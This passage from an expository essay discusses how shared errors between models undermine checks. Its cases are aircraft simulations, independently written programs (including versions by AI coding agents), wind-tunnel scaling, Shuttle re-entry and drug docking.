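and the shared error appears in the difference. For wings, several teams use *scale-resolving* simulations, which compute the larger eddies directly in parts of the flow. Near maximum lift they show less separation on the outer wing than RANS, and they gave the most accurate forces at the 2022 workshop. A team with only RANS programs could have discovered the false separation this way before any tunnel test.

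The third model does not have to be more accurate than the check, but its error, e3, must not be large enough to hide c. If e3 has a standard deviation of 1 and c is 0.5, one comparison is useless. An average over 16 plans has a standard error of 0.25, which is just enough to notice c, provided that e3 does not make the same plans look better. The difference also doesn't show which model is wrong. At low angles the scale-resolving methods were less accurate than RANS, so a team that always preferred them would sometimes have chosen the worse answer. This approach also misses any error that all three models share, such as the wrong shape for the wing. A physical model in a wind tunnel replaces the equations with real air, though at a smaller scale.

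When no such model exists, the team can change the suspected assumption in the model it has and see whether the score changes. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested the assumption that crystals are perfectly ordered by swapping atoms between positions and recalculating the energy. In 23 crystals from GNoME, the swaps changed the energy by a median of only 0.1 meV per atom, compared with 36 meV in ten crystals known from experiments. Heat at or below room temperature would be enough to mix the atoms in 18 of the 23, but in none of the ten. The researchers had picked the 23 from crystals that already looked suspicious, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in GNoME. But the test needs only more DFT runs, and a chemist can do it before choosing what to make.

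Changing one assumption works less well if the simulations still share another error. Duensing (2022) compared RANS computations of the workshop wing in open air with ones that included the tunnel walls. At one angle near maximum lift, the open-air version showed false separation on the outer wing, while in the version with walls the flow separated too early near the fuselage. Including the walls changed the score, but both versions were wrong, probably because both used RANS. Workshop participants have also replaced the assumption of steady flow. Slides from the AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop (2026) show that the false separation disappeared in some unsteady runs and remained in others.

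A large change in the score is thus a good reason to hold a plan back, but a small change is weak evidence that the plan is sound because, as with domain randomization, the team can vary only the assumptions it knows it has made. Before 2013, someone running an airflow program with a model that omitted the slat brackets could have varied the mesh, the turbulence model and the tunnel walls without thinking of the brackets.

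## Evidence from independently written programs

A team worried that its two models share errors can ask different people to write the second without seeing the first. Software engineers have tested whether errors in programs written this way are independent. They could run many tests because a trusted reference program can provide the right answer for each one.

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the majority decides the output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions early uses in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signals around Gothenburg,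 which turn red if two versions disagree. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on a huge number of test inputs and assuming that an output is correct whenever both agree. A simulation team makes the same assumption when it trusts a plan because V1 and V2 agree.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference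 program that had gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

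About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task prescribed. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Using programmers from two universities did not help either, because every shared fault found by then affected programs from both.

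### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual and the programmers "classroom programmers", and considered 200 tests far too few for software on which lives depend. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which only one of 82 faults found before acceptance occurred identically in two programs.

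Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. The average rate in one of those experiments was 27%, although Knight and Leveson concede that its test cases may have been deliberately difficult. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which were used only to decide whether a program was admitted to the experiment. The UCLA group had counted faults, not failures, in the six versions. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not show that failures are independent.

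The most convincing reply to the critics came from a NASA project that developed 20 versions by a method close to the one they had recommended. A group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed the failures and also concluded that they were not independent. This leaves little doubt that separately written programs can fail together more often than they would by chance, but the size of the effect may vary widely between tasks.

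Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) suggests that the anti-missile program could be close to a worst case because of *error masking*. Suppose an output is "true" if any of several conditions is true. A wrong value for one condition then changes the output only when all the others are false, say on a tenth of the inputs. If two versions each get the condition wrong 1% of the time, independently, each fails visibly on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail visibly on 0.1 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.001%, which is ten times the product of the two visible rates. Counting falls in a robot simulator masks errors in a similar way, because wrong friction in either simulator may have no visible effect until the robot is about to slip.

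Bishop also reports better results from a later flight-control experiment with much more testing. An average trio of versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version, compared with only 4 times less often in the NASA project. But testing removes some kinds of faults better than others. In an experiment with reactor-protection software, it eliminated 84 of 92 ordinary faults but only 2 of the 12 that came from the specification, so most of the remaining faults came from the one document that all the teams had used. A check on plans has the same weakness when it removes private errors and leaves the shared error c.

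### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the effect without assuming that the programmers communicate. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on input x. Separate teams make the choice of one version independent of the choice of another. For a given input, two versions therefore both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

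P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the product of the two average failure rates, which is what the joint failure rate would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above that product.

Suppose that half of all versions fail on 1% of inputs and none fail on the other 99%. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. A majority of three fails if at least two versions fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ for a given input, where θ is the fraction of all versions that fail on that input.

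| Event | If failures were independent | With the hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| A majority of three fails | 0.000075 | 0.005 |

Two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and a majority vote of three versions is no more reliable than a single version. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, instead of half, the vote would fail on 65% of those inputs, and adding versions would make failures more frequent.

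Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried a distribution they considered reasonable, with an average failure rate of 1 in 5,000 and no input that makes more than 10% of versions fail. Under that distribution, five versions reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Their formula averages over all the pairs that programmers might write, so two particular versions may still fail on entirely different inputs. A record of how a team's own two models fail is therefore better evidence about those models than the formula.

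### Forcing the versions to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended this to teams that use different development methods. An input that is hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If 1% of inputs are hard for each method and defeat half its versions, and the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the probability of a joint failure is again 0.0025. If the two sets overlap by half, it is 0.00125. If they do not overlap at all, it is zero, which is lower than if the methods failed independently. Bishop describes real pairs of faults that never made both programs wrong at the same time, because one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0.

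Using two methods is also a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which is better. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a pair with one version from each method fails together no more often than the average for a pair written with A and a pair written with B. It can still fail together more often than two versions written with the better method.

However, keeping teams apart can reduce the errors that programmers make but leave more errors in the specification, which affect every version. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements.

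### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs on their own. They tried 69 combinations of agent tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed 200 admission tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. One version with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected 115, so the ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence among the other versions.

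One mistake caused most of the shared failures. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several tools. Some Gemini versions also had a fault much like the cosine fault of 1986, because they compared a different angle that is equivalent only in exact arithmetic.

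Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in every possible trio of the 48 versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for trios, but the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. These figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. Trios with at least two of these versions would then fail on all 419, and the other trios would hardly ever fail. Of the 17,296 trios, 5,406 include at least two of the 18 versions, which gives a mean of 5,406 · 419/17,296 = 131. The vote almost eliminated the errors peculiar to one version, including most of the worst version's 10,469 failures, but it did not correct the shared mistake when at least two members of a trio had made it.

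Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful despite the dependence. That is fair if a team can't tell good versions from bad ones. But the versions by OpenAI's Codex that passed the admission tests never failed, so choosing Codex would have been better than voting. Nobody could have known this before the million tests, and the study used only one specification and one program per combination, so it doesn't show that Codex would do best on another task.

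In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered more tasks. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After removing programs that failed basic tests, they compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. On average, 66% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For tests at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts this if some tests are harder than others.

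A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and asking for unconventional solutions hardly helped. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone and 97% with its strongest partner.

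Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals, such as a grid's dimensions, to decide whether values on the grid were connected, and ignored how the values were arranged. A team that compared only test results would have overestimated how diverse these programs were. The twelve models were not the strongest available in 2026. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but the study can't show whether the remaining mistakes would be less alike.

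### How far the comparison with simulators goes

Two simulators also share a specification, including the drawings of the robot, the description of the task and the list of physical effects to model. They share hard cases too, such as a foot hitting the ground or the flow over a wing that is about to stall. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, x becomes a plan and θ(x) the fraction of plausible simulators that would wrongly accept it. Having a separate team write the second simulator does not lower θ(x) for the hard plans.

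A program is correct if it meets its specification, but a simulator can meet its specification and still be wrong about nature. The airflow programs that left out the slat brackets, for example, did what their developers intended. Bishop warns that software diversity may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Knight and Leveson used a carefully corrected specification and a reference program, so their experiment measured the mistakes programmers shared and excluded errors in the specification. The errors of two simulators can therefore be more dependent than those of the 27 programs.

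The tests differ too. Both experiments with the anti-missile program used random inputs, but a plan comes from a search that favours the first model's errors. What matters then is how often the second version fails when the first has already failed:

P(second fails, given that the first fails) = E[θ²]/E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, both versions fail on one random input in 400. But if a search has found an input on which the first version fails, the second also fails on it half the time. This assumes that the search finds failures in proportion to how common they are. A search for the highest score might concentrate on the hardest cases, where the second version is even more likely to fail.

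### The value of a second version

The same calculation shows how useful a second version can be even if it isn't independent. When one version failed on an input in Knight and Leveson's data, a second version chosen at random also failed on it 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average failure rate, but the second version would still have exposed 98% of the first one's failures. In the experiment with coding agents, if 18 of the 48 versions did make the same mistake, a second version would have exposed it only 64% of the time.

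The benefit of voting varies as much. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculate in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that trios of the 1986 programs failed 19 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been over 600. In the NASA data, the factor ranged from 2 to 64, depending on which sensors had failed. Better versions sometimes gained more from voting and sometimes less, so the quality of two models doesn't reliably predict how much using them together will help.

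A team should therefore not multiply its two models' error rates to estimate how often both will accept a bad plan. If the lower-fidelity model wrongly accepts 10% of bad plans and the higher-fidelity simulator wrongly accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent, but the actual rate could be anything up to 5%.

For the same money, two models built on different principles are likely to be worth more than two built by separate teams using the same method. Aircraft designers go further and use what Littlewood and colleagues call *functional diversity*, for example by installing instruments that estimate speed from different physical effects. Bishop recommends diversity at this level because, unlike separately written versions of the same program, it can also protect against a wrong specification.

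## Wind tunnels and other physical mockups

A wind tunnel tests a scale model in real air, so a wrong turbulence model or a programming mistake can't affect the airflow. This often makes it a more independent check than a second simulator. But the scale model is much smaller than the aircraft, and the air in the tunnel has a different pressure and temperature from the air in flight. If the design program assumes the tunnel's conditions, or if its developers adjusted it to fit tunnel data, the program and the tunnel test can both be wrong about the real aircraft in the same way.

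### Mach number, Reynolds number and the boundary layer

Air flows around a small model as it does around a large aircraft of the same shape if certain ratios are equal. One is the *Mach number*, the speed of the air divided by the speed of sound, which determines how much the air compresses and whether shock waves form. Another is the *Reynolds number*, which compares the momentum of the air with its viscosity, or internal friction:

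Re = ρVL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed and μ its viscosity. L is a length, usually the wing's *chord* (the distance from its front edge to its back edge).

Friction matters mostly in the *boundary layer*, the thin layer in which the air slows from full speed to a standstill at the surface. This layer is smooth (laminar) at the front of the wing and becomes turbulent further back, a change called *transition*. A turbulent layer's thickness relative to the chord is roughly proportional to 1/Re^(1/5). If a model has a tenth of the aircraft's Reynolds number, its turbulent boundary layer is therefore about 1.6 times too thick for its size (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.6).

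At low speeds, faster air can make up for a small model. An airliner's cruising speed is too high for this, because air ten times as fast would turn Mach 0.85 into Mach 8.5. For a given gas, Mason, in *Transonic Aerodynamics Wind Tunnel Testing Considerations*, a set of course slides, shows that

Re is proportional to p·M·L / T^1.4

where p is the pressure, M the Mach number and T the absolute temperature. Suppose a 1/30-scale model sits in air at sea-level pressure and 15 °C, and the aircraft cruises at the same Mach number at an altitude of 11 kilometres. The tunnel's pressure is 4.5 times as high, but its warmer air lowers the Reynolds number by a factor of 1.5. The model therefore has 4.5/(1.5 · 30), or a tenth, of the aircraft's Reynolds number. Laster, Stanewsky and colleagues (1998), in *Reynolds Number Scaling at Transonic Speeds*, report a shortfall of about ten times or more for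 most tunnels used to develop aircraft.

Mockups of other machines have similar conflicts. A quarter-scale walking robot made of the same materials has 1/64 of the weight, and its legs have 1/16 of the cross-section, so the stress in them is a quarter of the full-size value. The small robot also topples in half the time. It would be a poor test of leg strength, and it would need a faster controller than the full-size robot.

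### A shock wave in the wrong place

Loving's NASA study *Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* compared pressures on a cargo transport's wing in flight with those on a wind-tunnel model. Loving does not name the aircraft, but it was probably the Lockheed C-141, since Mason uses "the C-141 problem" to illustrate errors from a low Reynolds number.

At Mach 0.75 and a lift close to that of normal cruise, the pressures along the wing followed nearly the same curve in the tunnel and in flight. At Mach 0.85, which was faster than the aircraft normally cruised, the curves differed. The air over the top of the wing sped up to about Mach 1.3 and then slowed abruptly in a shock wave, which sat about 20% of the chord further back in flight than in the tunnel.

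The sudden rise in pressure at a shock can make the boundary layer separate from the wing. Loving reasoned that the model's thicker boundary layer pushed the shock and the separation forward. At Mach 0.75 the wing had no shock, so the extra thickness hardly mattered, and the good match at that speed was no evidence that the tunnel results would be accurate at Mach 0.85.

To test whether the flexing of the real wing explained the difference, researchers first tried several twisted wing shapes in the tunnel, but these had little effect. Loving then turned to the *transition strip*, a narrow band of roughness that tunnel engineers put near the front of a model's wing. The strip makes the boundary layer turbulent almost from the start, as it usually is on a large aircraft, but the turbulent layer then thickens over nearly the whole chord.

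Loving moved the strip back from 7.5% of the chord to 50%, and finally removed it. Each time, the turbulent layer had less distance to grow, and the shock moved back. Without the strip, the shock was practically where it had been in flight. He also calculated that the layer's relative thickness at the back edge of the wing was the same on the model without the strip as on the aircraft. This makes the explanation more convincing than the shock's position alone would, because he already knew the flight result when he moved the strip.

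At Mach 0.85, the model without a strip had a lift-to-drag ratio about 20% higher than with the strip in its usual place. Its centre of pressure, the point where the total air force effectively acts, was 11% further back, presumably as a share of the chord. Such a shift pushes the nose down, which the tail has to balance. Both figures compare two tunnel tests, so they only suggest the size of the error in flight. Part of the improvement in lift-to-drag ratio probably came from lower friction where the air over the front half of the wing was laminar, and a full-size aircraft would have less laminar flow.

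Loving calls his conclusion tentative. It rests on one wing, and the later tests used a slightly different fuselage and no tail. He also found signs of the same problem at Mach 0.75 when the wing produced more lift than in cruise, a condition where shocks also form. A team therefore can't treat a tunnel as reliable below a certain speed without also stating the lift.

A wind tunnel can rank designs incorrectly if its errors differ between them. According to Laster and colleagues, aircraft developers often tacitly assume that the errors are about the same for every design they compare, but an error that depends on a shock also depends on the shape of the wing. Suppose the tunnel gives one wing a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 and another 16. If only the second has a strong shock and its ratio is 15% higher in flight, it reaches 18.4 and is the better wing.

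A design program can share this error because engineers have to run it at the tunnel's Reynolds number to compare its results with a tunnel test. If they also search for wing shapes at that setting, the program and the tunnel may both place the shock too far forward, and close agreement between them will not reveal the error. Rerunning the best designs at the flight Reynolds number is a simple precaution. If a wing loses its advantage there, the tunnel test at the lower number can't show that it is a good choice.

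### The Space Shuttle's first re-entry

The Space Shuttle's orbiter carried a crew on its first orbital flight, in April 1981. *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, by Young, Underwood and colleagues, describes how engineers predicted the orbiter's behaviour from more than 27,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests and estimated how wrong these predictions might be.

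They repeated tests with different tunnels, models and teams to find the smallest error they should expect. In one comparison near the speed of sound, the coefficient for the pitching moment, which turns the nose up or down, varied by about 0.006. They then compared tunnel predictions with flights of earlier aircraft of similar shape, but those records ended below Mach 3. At higher speeds, where they could still treat air as an ideal gas, they usually multiplied the error allowance from the repeated tests by 1.5. This was a weak basis for an error limit, because differences between tunnel results don't reveal an error that all the tunnels share.

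The orbiter's predicted balance was accurate from Mach 10 down to Mach 3. Above Mach 10, the nose tended to pitch up more than expected, by about 0.03 in the same coefficient. The body flap, a panel below the main engines, had to move about 16 degrees to hold the orbiter at the right angle. This was twice as far as predicted, and the flap's limit was 22.5 degrees. The predicted centre of pressure was off by up to 0.7% of the vehicle's length, or 23 centimetres.

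Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, traced the error to the chemistry of very hot air. At Mach 24, the air behind the orbiter's shock wave gets so hot that its molecules break apart. This lowers γ, the ratio of specific heats, which affects how far the pressure drops when a gas expands. Near the orbiter's underside, γ fell from the usual 1.4 to about 1.14. The pressure under the last fifth of the vehicle was therefore lower than in the tunnels, so there was less upward force on the tail and the nose rose.

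The air in ordinary hypersonic tunnels never gets this hot, so the tests did not show the effect. Young and colleagues report that a 1974 study had predicted a nose-up shift from hot-air chemistry, but the programs of the time could not handle the orbiter's full shape, and engineers did not trust them enough to correct the tunnel results. They instead added an estimate of the effect to the allowance for error. The engineers knew of the shared error and its direction but underestimated its size, and the actual error was well outside the allowance.

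Later tests show which condition the tunnels had to reproduce.

| Test | Mach number | γ near the underside | Pitching moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air tunnels | 6 and 10 | 1.4 | close to the prediction |
| Helium tunnel | 20 | 1.67 | strongly nose-down compared with flight |
| Heavy-gas tunnel | 6 | about 1.15 | 0.027 to 0.029 more nose-up than in air |
| First re-entry | about 24 | about 1.14 (computed) | about 0.03 more nose-up than predicted |

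The helium tunnel closely matched the flight's Mach and Reynolds numbers but gave the wrong result because helium's γ is too high. The heavy-gas tunnel used carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) at a quarter of the flight Mach number and reproduced the shift because CF₄ has nearly the right γ. Matching more of the flight conditions does not help if the tunnel doesn't match the one that causes the effect.

Brauckmann and colleagues knew the flight result before they chose these tests, and other explanations were available, such as friction in the thin air at high altitude. However, *Extrapolation from Wind Tunnel to Flight*, by Muylaert, Walpot and colleagues, describes a different kind of test that also supports the chemical explanation, run in two European tunnels that briefly produce gas hot enough to react. Calculations that include the reactions agree less exactly. They give a shift of 0.028 with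 the flap at 16.3 degrees, close to the flight value, but 0.040 with the flap flat, whereas the shift in the heavy gas was almost the same in both positions.

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA tested models with various kinds of damage in both air and CF₄ tunnels at Mach 6 (Brauckmann and Scallion, 2004, *Experimental Hypersonic Aerodynamic Characteristics of the Space Shuttle Orbiter*). If results differ between two such tunnels, a team has reason to suspect that hot-air chemistry will matter in flight.

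The first re-entry also revealed an error that nobody had a suitable test for. The orbiter swung sideways by up to 4 degrees as it began its first banked turn, although simulations had predicted 1 degree. Young and colleagues explain that engineers had misjudged how exhaust from the control jets disturbs the surrounding flow. When their paper was written, researchers still didn't know which quantity a tunnel test must match to reproduce this disturbance.

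### High-Reynolds-number tunnels

Mason's formula gives three ways to raise the Reynolds number at a fixed Mach number: a larger model, a higher pressure or a lower temperature. Larger models need larger tunnels, which are expensive. Higher pressure increases the load on the model, because that load is proportional to

q = (γ/2)·p·M²

Temperature does not appear in this formula, so cooling the gas raises the Reynolds number without increasing the load. Cooling from 15 °C to −157 °C multiplies the Reynolds number by about 3.5. The National Transonic Facility (NTF) at NASA's Langley Research Center both pressurizes and cools its gas, using nitrogen at up to nine atmospheres and temperatures down to 77 kelvins (−196 °C).

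Even the NTF has trouble reaching the conditions of the largest aircraft. *Off-Design Reynolds Number Effects for a Supersonic Transport* (Owens, Wahls and Rivers) estimates that a planned 300-seat supersonic airliner would have a Reynolds number of at least 120 million at Mach 0.9. Ordinary tunnels reach 10 to 30 million with such a design. The researchers tested a 2.2% scale model in the NTF at up to 120 million, but *Reynolds Number Effects on a Supersonic Transport at Transonic Conditions* (Wahls, Owens and Rivers, 2001) reports that problems with the model's motion limited most tests at Mach 0.9 to 80 million.

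High pressure also bends the model. At the highest load, the dynamic pressure was about 13 tonnes per square metre, and the thin outer wing could twist by one to two degrees. Owens and colleagues note that in earlier tests of subsonic airliners, bending changed the results about as much as the Reynolds number did, sometimes in the opposite direction. A team that only raised the pressure could therefore wrongly conclude that the Reynolds number had no effect.

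The team separated the effects of bending and Reynolds number by controlling pressure and temperature independently. They held the Reynolds number at 30 million and varied the pressure to measure how much bending alone changed the lift and drag. They then used this result to adjust the measurements at other Reynolds numbers to a common load. The adjusted measurements showed that Reynolds number generally had small effects on their design. As it rose, drag fell about as much as friction theory predicts, and the nose-down moment increased. Testing at a lower Reynolds number would therefore have done less harm here than in Loving's case, but the team could not have known this without these tests.

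Boeing and NASA tested a model of the 777 in the same tunnel. *Investigation of transonic Reynolds number scaling on a twin-engine transport* (Curtin, Bogue and colleagues, 2003) covers Reynolds numbers from 3 to 40 million, a range over which the relative thickness of a turbulent boundary layer changes by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers separated the effects of bending in the same way and compared the results at the flight Reynolds number with flight measurements. This comparison checks the tunnel's results against real flight, which tunnel tests alone cannot do. They also discuss the need for a way to predict flight performance from tests at lower Reynolds numbers.

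Such a method is needed because most testing still has to be done in ordinary tunnels. Laster and colleagues cite a study that estimated a new, highly productive tunnel would cost more than a billion dollars and reach a Reynolds number of only 30 million, while modern military aircraft fly at 20 to 200 million. Because very cold tunnels produce results more slowly than ordinary ones, Laster and colleagues expected aircraft companies to use the cold tunnels mainly to test their correction methods.

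### Corrections for ordinary tunnels

As an interim measure, Loving advised repeating tunnel tests with the transition strip in several positions. If the shock or the centre of pressure barely moves, the boundary layer's thickness probably has little influence on the design. If it moves a lot, the team should not rely on the usual test. This check takes only a few extra tunnel runs, and a team can do it before any flight data exist.

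To predict the flight result, the team must also know which strip position corresponds to flight. Some engineers calculate the thickness expected at the back edge of the real wing and place the strip to match it. Laster and colleagues warn that these techniques are unreliable wherever the flow separates, which includes many of the cases that need correcting. Noise, turbulence and the tunnel walls can also change the results in ways that look like Reynolds number effects.

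A computer program can estimate how results change between the tunnel's Reynolds number and the aircraft's. In 1998 one detailed computation took days or weeks, while a tunnel could produce about a hundred data points an hour. Computers are now much faster, but some computations for the high-lift workshops still show false flow separation near maximum lift. The workshops also judge programs by tunnel measurements. Laster and colleagues wrote that low-speed tunnels fell short of flight Reynolds numbers by a factor of two to six, so a program that reproduces such a test may still be wrong about the full-size wing.

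Using the design program for this correction also makes the check less independent. Suppose a program predicts a new wing's lift accurately at the tunnel's Reynolds number but overestimates it by 5% at the flight Reynolds number. If the team adds the program's predicted change to a correct tunnel measurement, its estimate of the lift in flight will be 5% too high, just like the original prediction. The team would do better to make the correction with a program based on different assumptions, or to report the uncorrected measurement alongside the corrected one.

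The last remedy is to measure how far off tunnel predictions were for earlier aircraft and apply the same correction to the new one. Laster and colleagues find this more promising for airliners, which usually change little from one model to the next, than for military aircraft, which are often new kinds of design. They write that almost every military aircraft programme has had significant surprises in flight, and cite the F-18E/F fighter, which had *wing drop*, a sudden roll to one side. The flight records available for correcting the Shuttle's predictions ended at Mach 3, far below the speeds at which its balance went wrong.

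A team can also use a search to choose which conditions to test in the tunnel. *An Application of Anti-Optimization in the Process of Validating Aerodynamic Codes* (Cruz, 2003) searched for the conditions in which a program and a wind tunnel disagree most. This finds errors that ordinary test points may miss, but it steers the team away from conditions in which the two agree because they share an error. The team should therefore also test some conditions in which the full-size machine is most likely to behave differently from the wind-tunnel model, even if the program and the tunnel agree there.

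## Drug screening, from docking scores to laboratory assays

Like aircraft designers, chemists looking for a new drug finish with a physical test, but they start with far more candidates. Suppliers offer billions of molecules that nobody has made yet but they can make to order. A *docking* program estimates how well each molecule fits a particular protein, slower calculations may recheck the best ones, and a laboratory makes up to a few hundred and measures whether they bind. Docking is the faster, less accurate model, and the slower calculation is the check. The laboratory test, or *assay*, measures the true value, at least if the question is only whether the molecule acts on the protein.

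In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) went straight from docking and a few simple filters to the laboratory. Their target was AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. The table shows how many molecules remained after each stage.

| Stage | Molecules left |
|---|---|
| Library | 13.2 billion |
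| Negatively charged, according to a prediction program | 360 million |
| Docking score better than the threshold | 50,165 |
| Hydrogen-bonding groups mostly matched by the protein | 46,746 |
| One representative per group of similar molecules | 6,941 |
| Chosen for synthesis | 303 |
| Successfully made | 241 |
| Active in the assay | 106 |

The first cut relies on earlier experiments, in which nearly all AmpC inhibitors carried a negative charge. To choose the 303, the researchers also removed molecules closely related to known inhibitors and inspected the candidates by eye.

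### How docking scores a molecule

A docking program places a molecule in many positions and shapes in the protein's binding site, usually a pocket on the protein's surface. It scores each of these *poses* by adding up the estimated attractions and repulsions between the atoms, often with a penalty for the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water (*desolvation*). The score of the best pose is V1.

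Ideally, the score would equal the binding free energy ΔG, which determines the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein:

K = exp(ΔG / RT)

Here R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and K is in moles per litre. A lower K means tighter binding. At room temperature, K falls tenfold for every 1.36 kcal/mol decrease in ΔG. Most docking scores are not realistic values of ΔG. Mailhot and colleagues' threshold of −83 kcal/mol would imply a K of about 10⁻⁶¹, far tighter than any real molecule binds, so the scores are useful only for ranking.

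Scoring functions on a more realistic scale are still imprecise. *Evaluating molecular docking for binding affinity predictions* compared two of them with measured affinities. Their typical errors were 1.8 and 2.4 kcal/mol, or factors of about 20 and 60 in the binding constant K. On average, they explained 32% and 14% of the variation in affinity. The results depended strongly on the protein and on which of its structures the researchers used.

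Many of these errors come from shortcuts that save time. Programs often treat the protein as rigid. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* notes that they also often ignore entropy, including the freedom of movement that a flexible molecule loses when it binds. *Virtual Screening of Peptide Libraries* says that scoring functions can be too "soft", meaning too tolerant of a poor fit, which produces many false positives.

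Mailhot and colleagues estimate that, with these shortcuts, building a three-dimensional model of a molecule and docking it takes about 30 seconds on one processor. On 5,000 processors, the 360 million charged molecules would take 25 days and the whole library two and a half years. ChemSTEP, the method they introduced, avoids most of this work. It docks a random sample, picks up to 100 good scorers that differ from one another, docks the molecules most similar to these, and repeats. It found about three quarters of the high-scoring molecules by docking roughly 0.1% of the library. It finds high-scoring molecules faster but does not make the scores more accurate.

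### Larger libraries give better fits and more artifacts

A larger library contains more molecules that really fit. Researchers docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then compared random subsets of different sizes. Each time the library grew tenfold, the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by about the same amount.

The best scores improved faster than that because errors in the scoring function inflated them. Chemists call the molecules with these inflated scores *artifacts*. For the dopamine D4 receptor, they were mostly molecules bent into strained shapes that they would rarely adopt. For the sigma-2 receptor, some had desolvation penalties that were too low, and others were in the wrong *tautomer*, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against this receptor, more than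 98 of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer. Almost no artifacts ranked below the top 100,000, whereas ordinary scoring errors occur throughout the ranking.

Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact and artifacts always score best. A library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100 places. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill the entire top 100, so chemists who paid to synthesize those 100 molecules would learn only about errors in their docking program.

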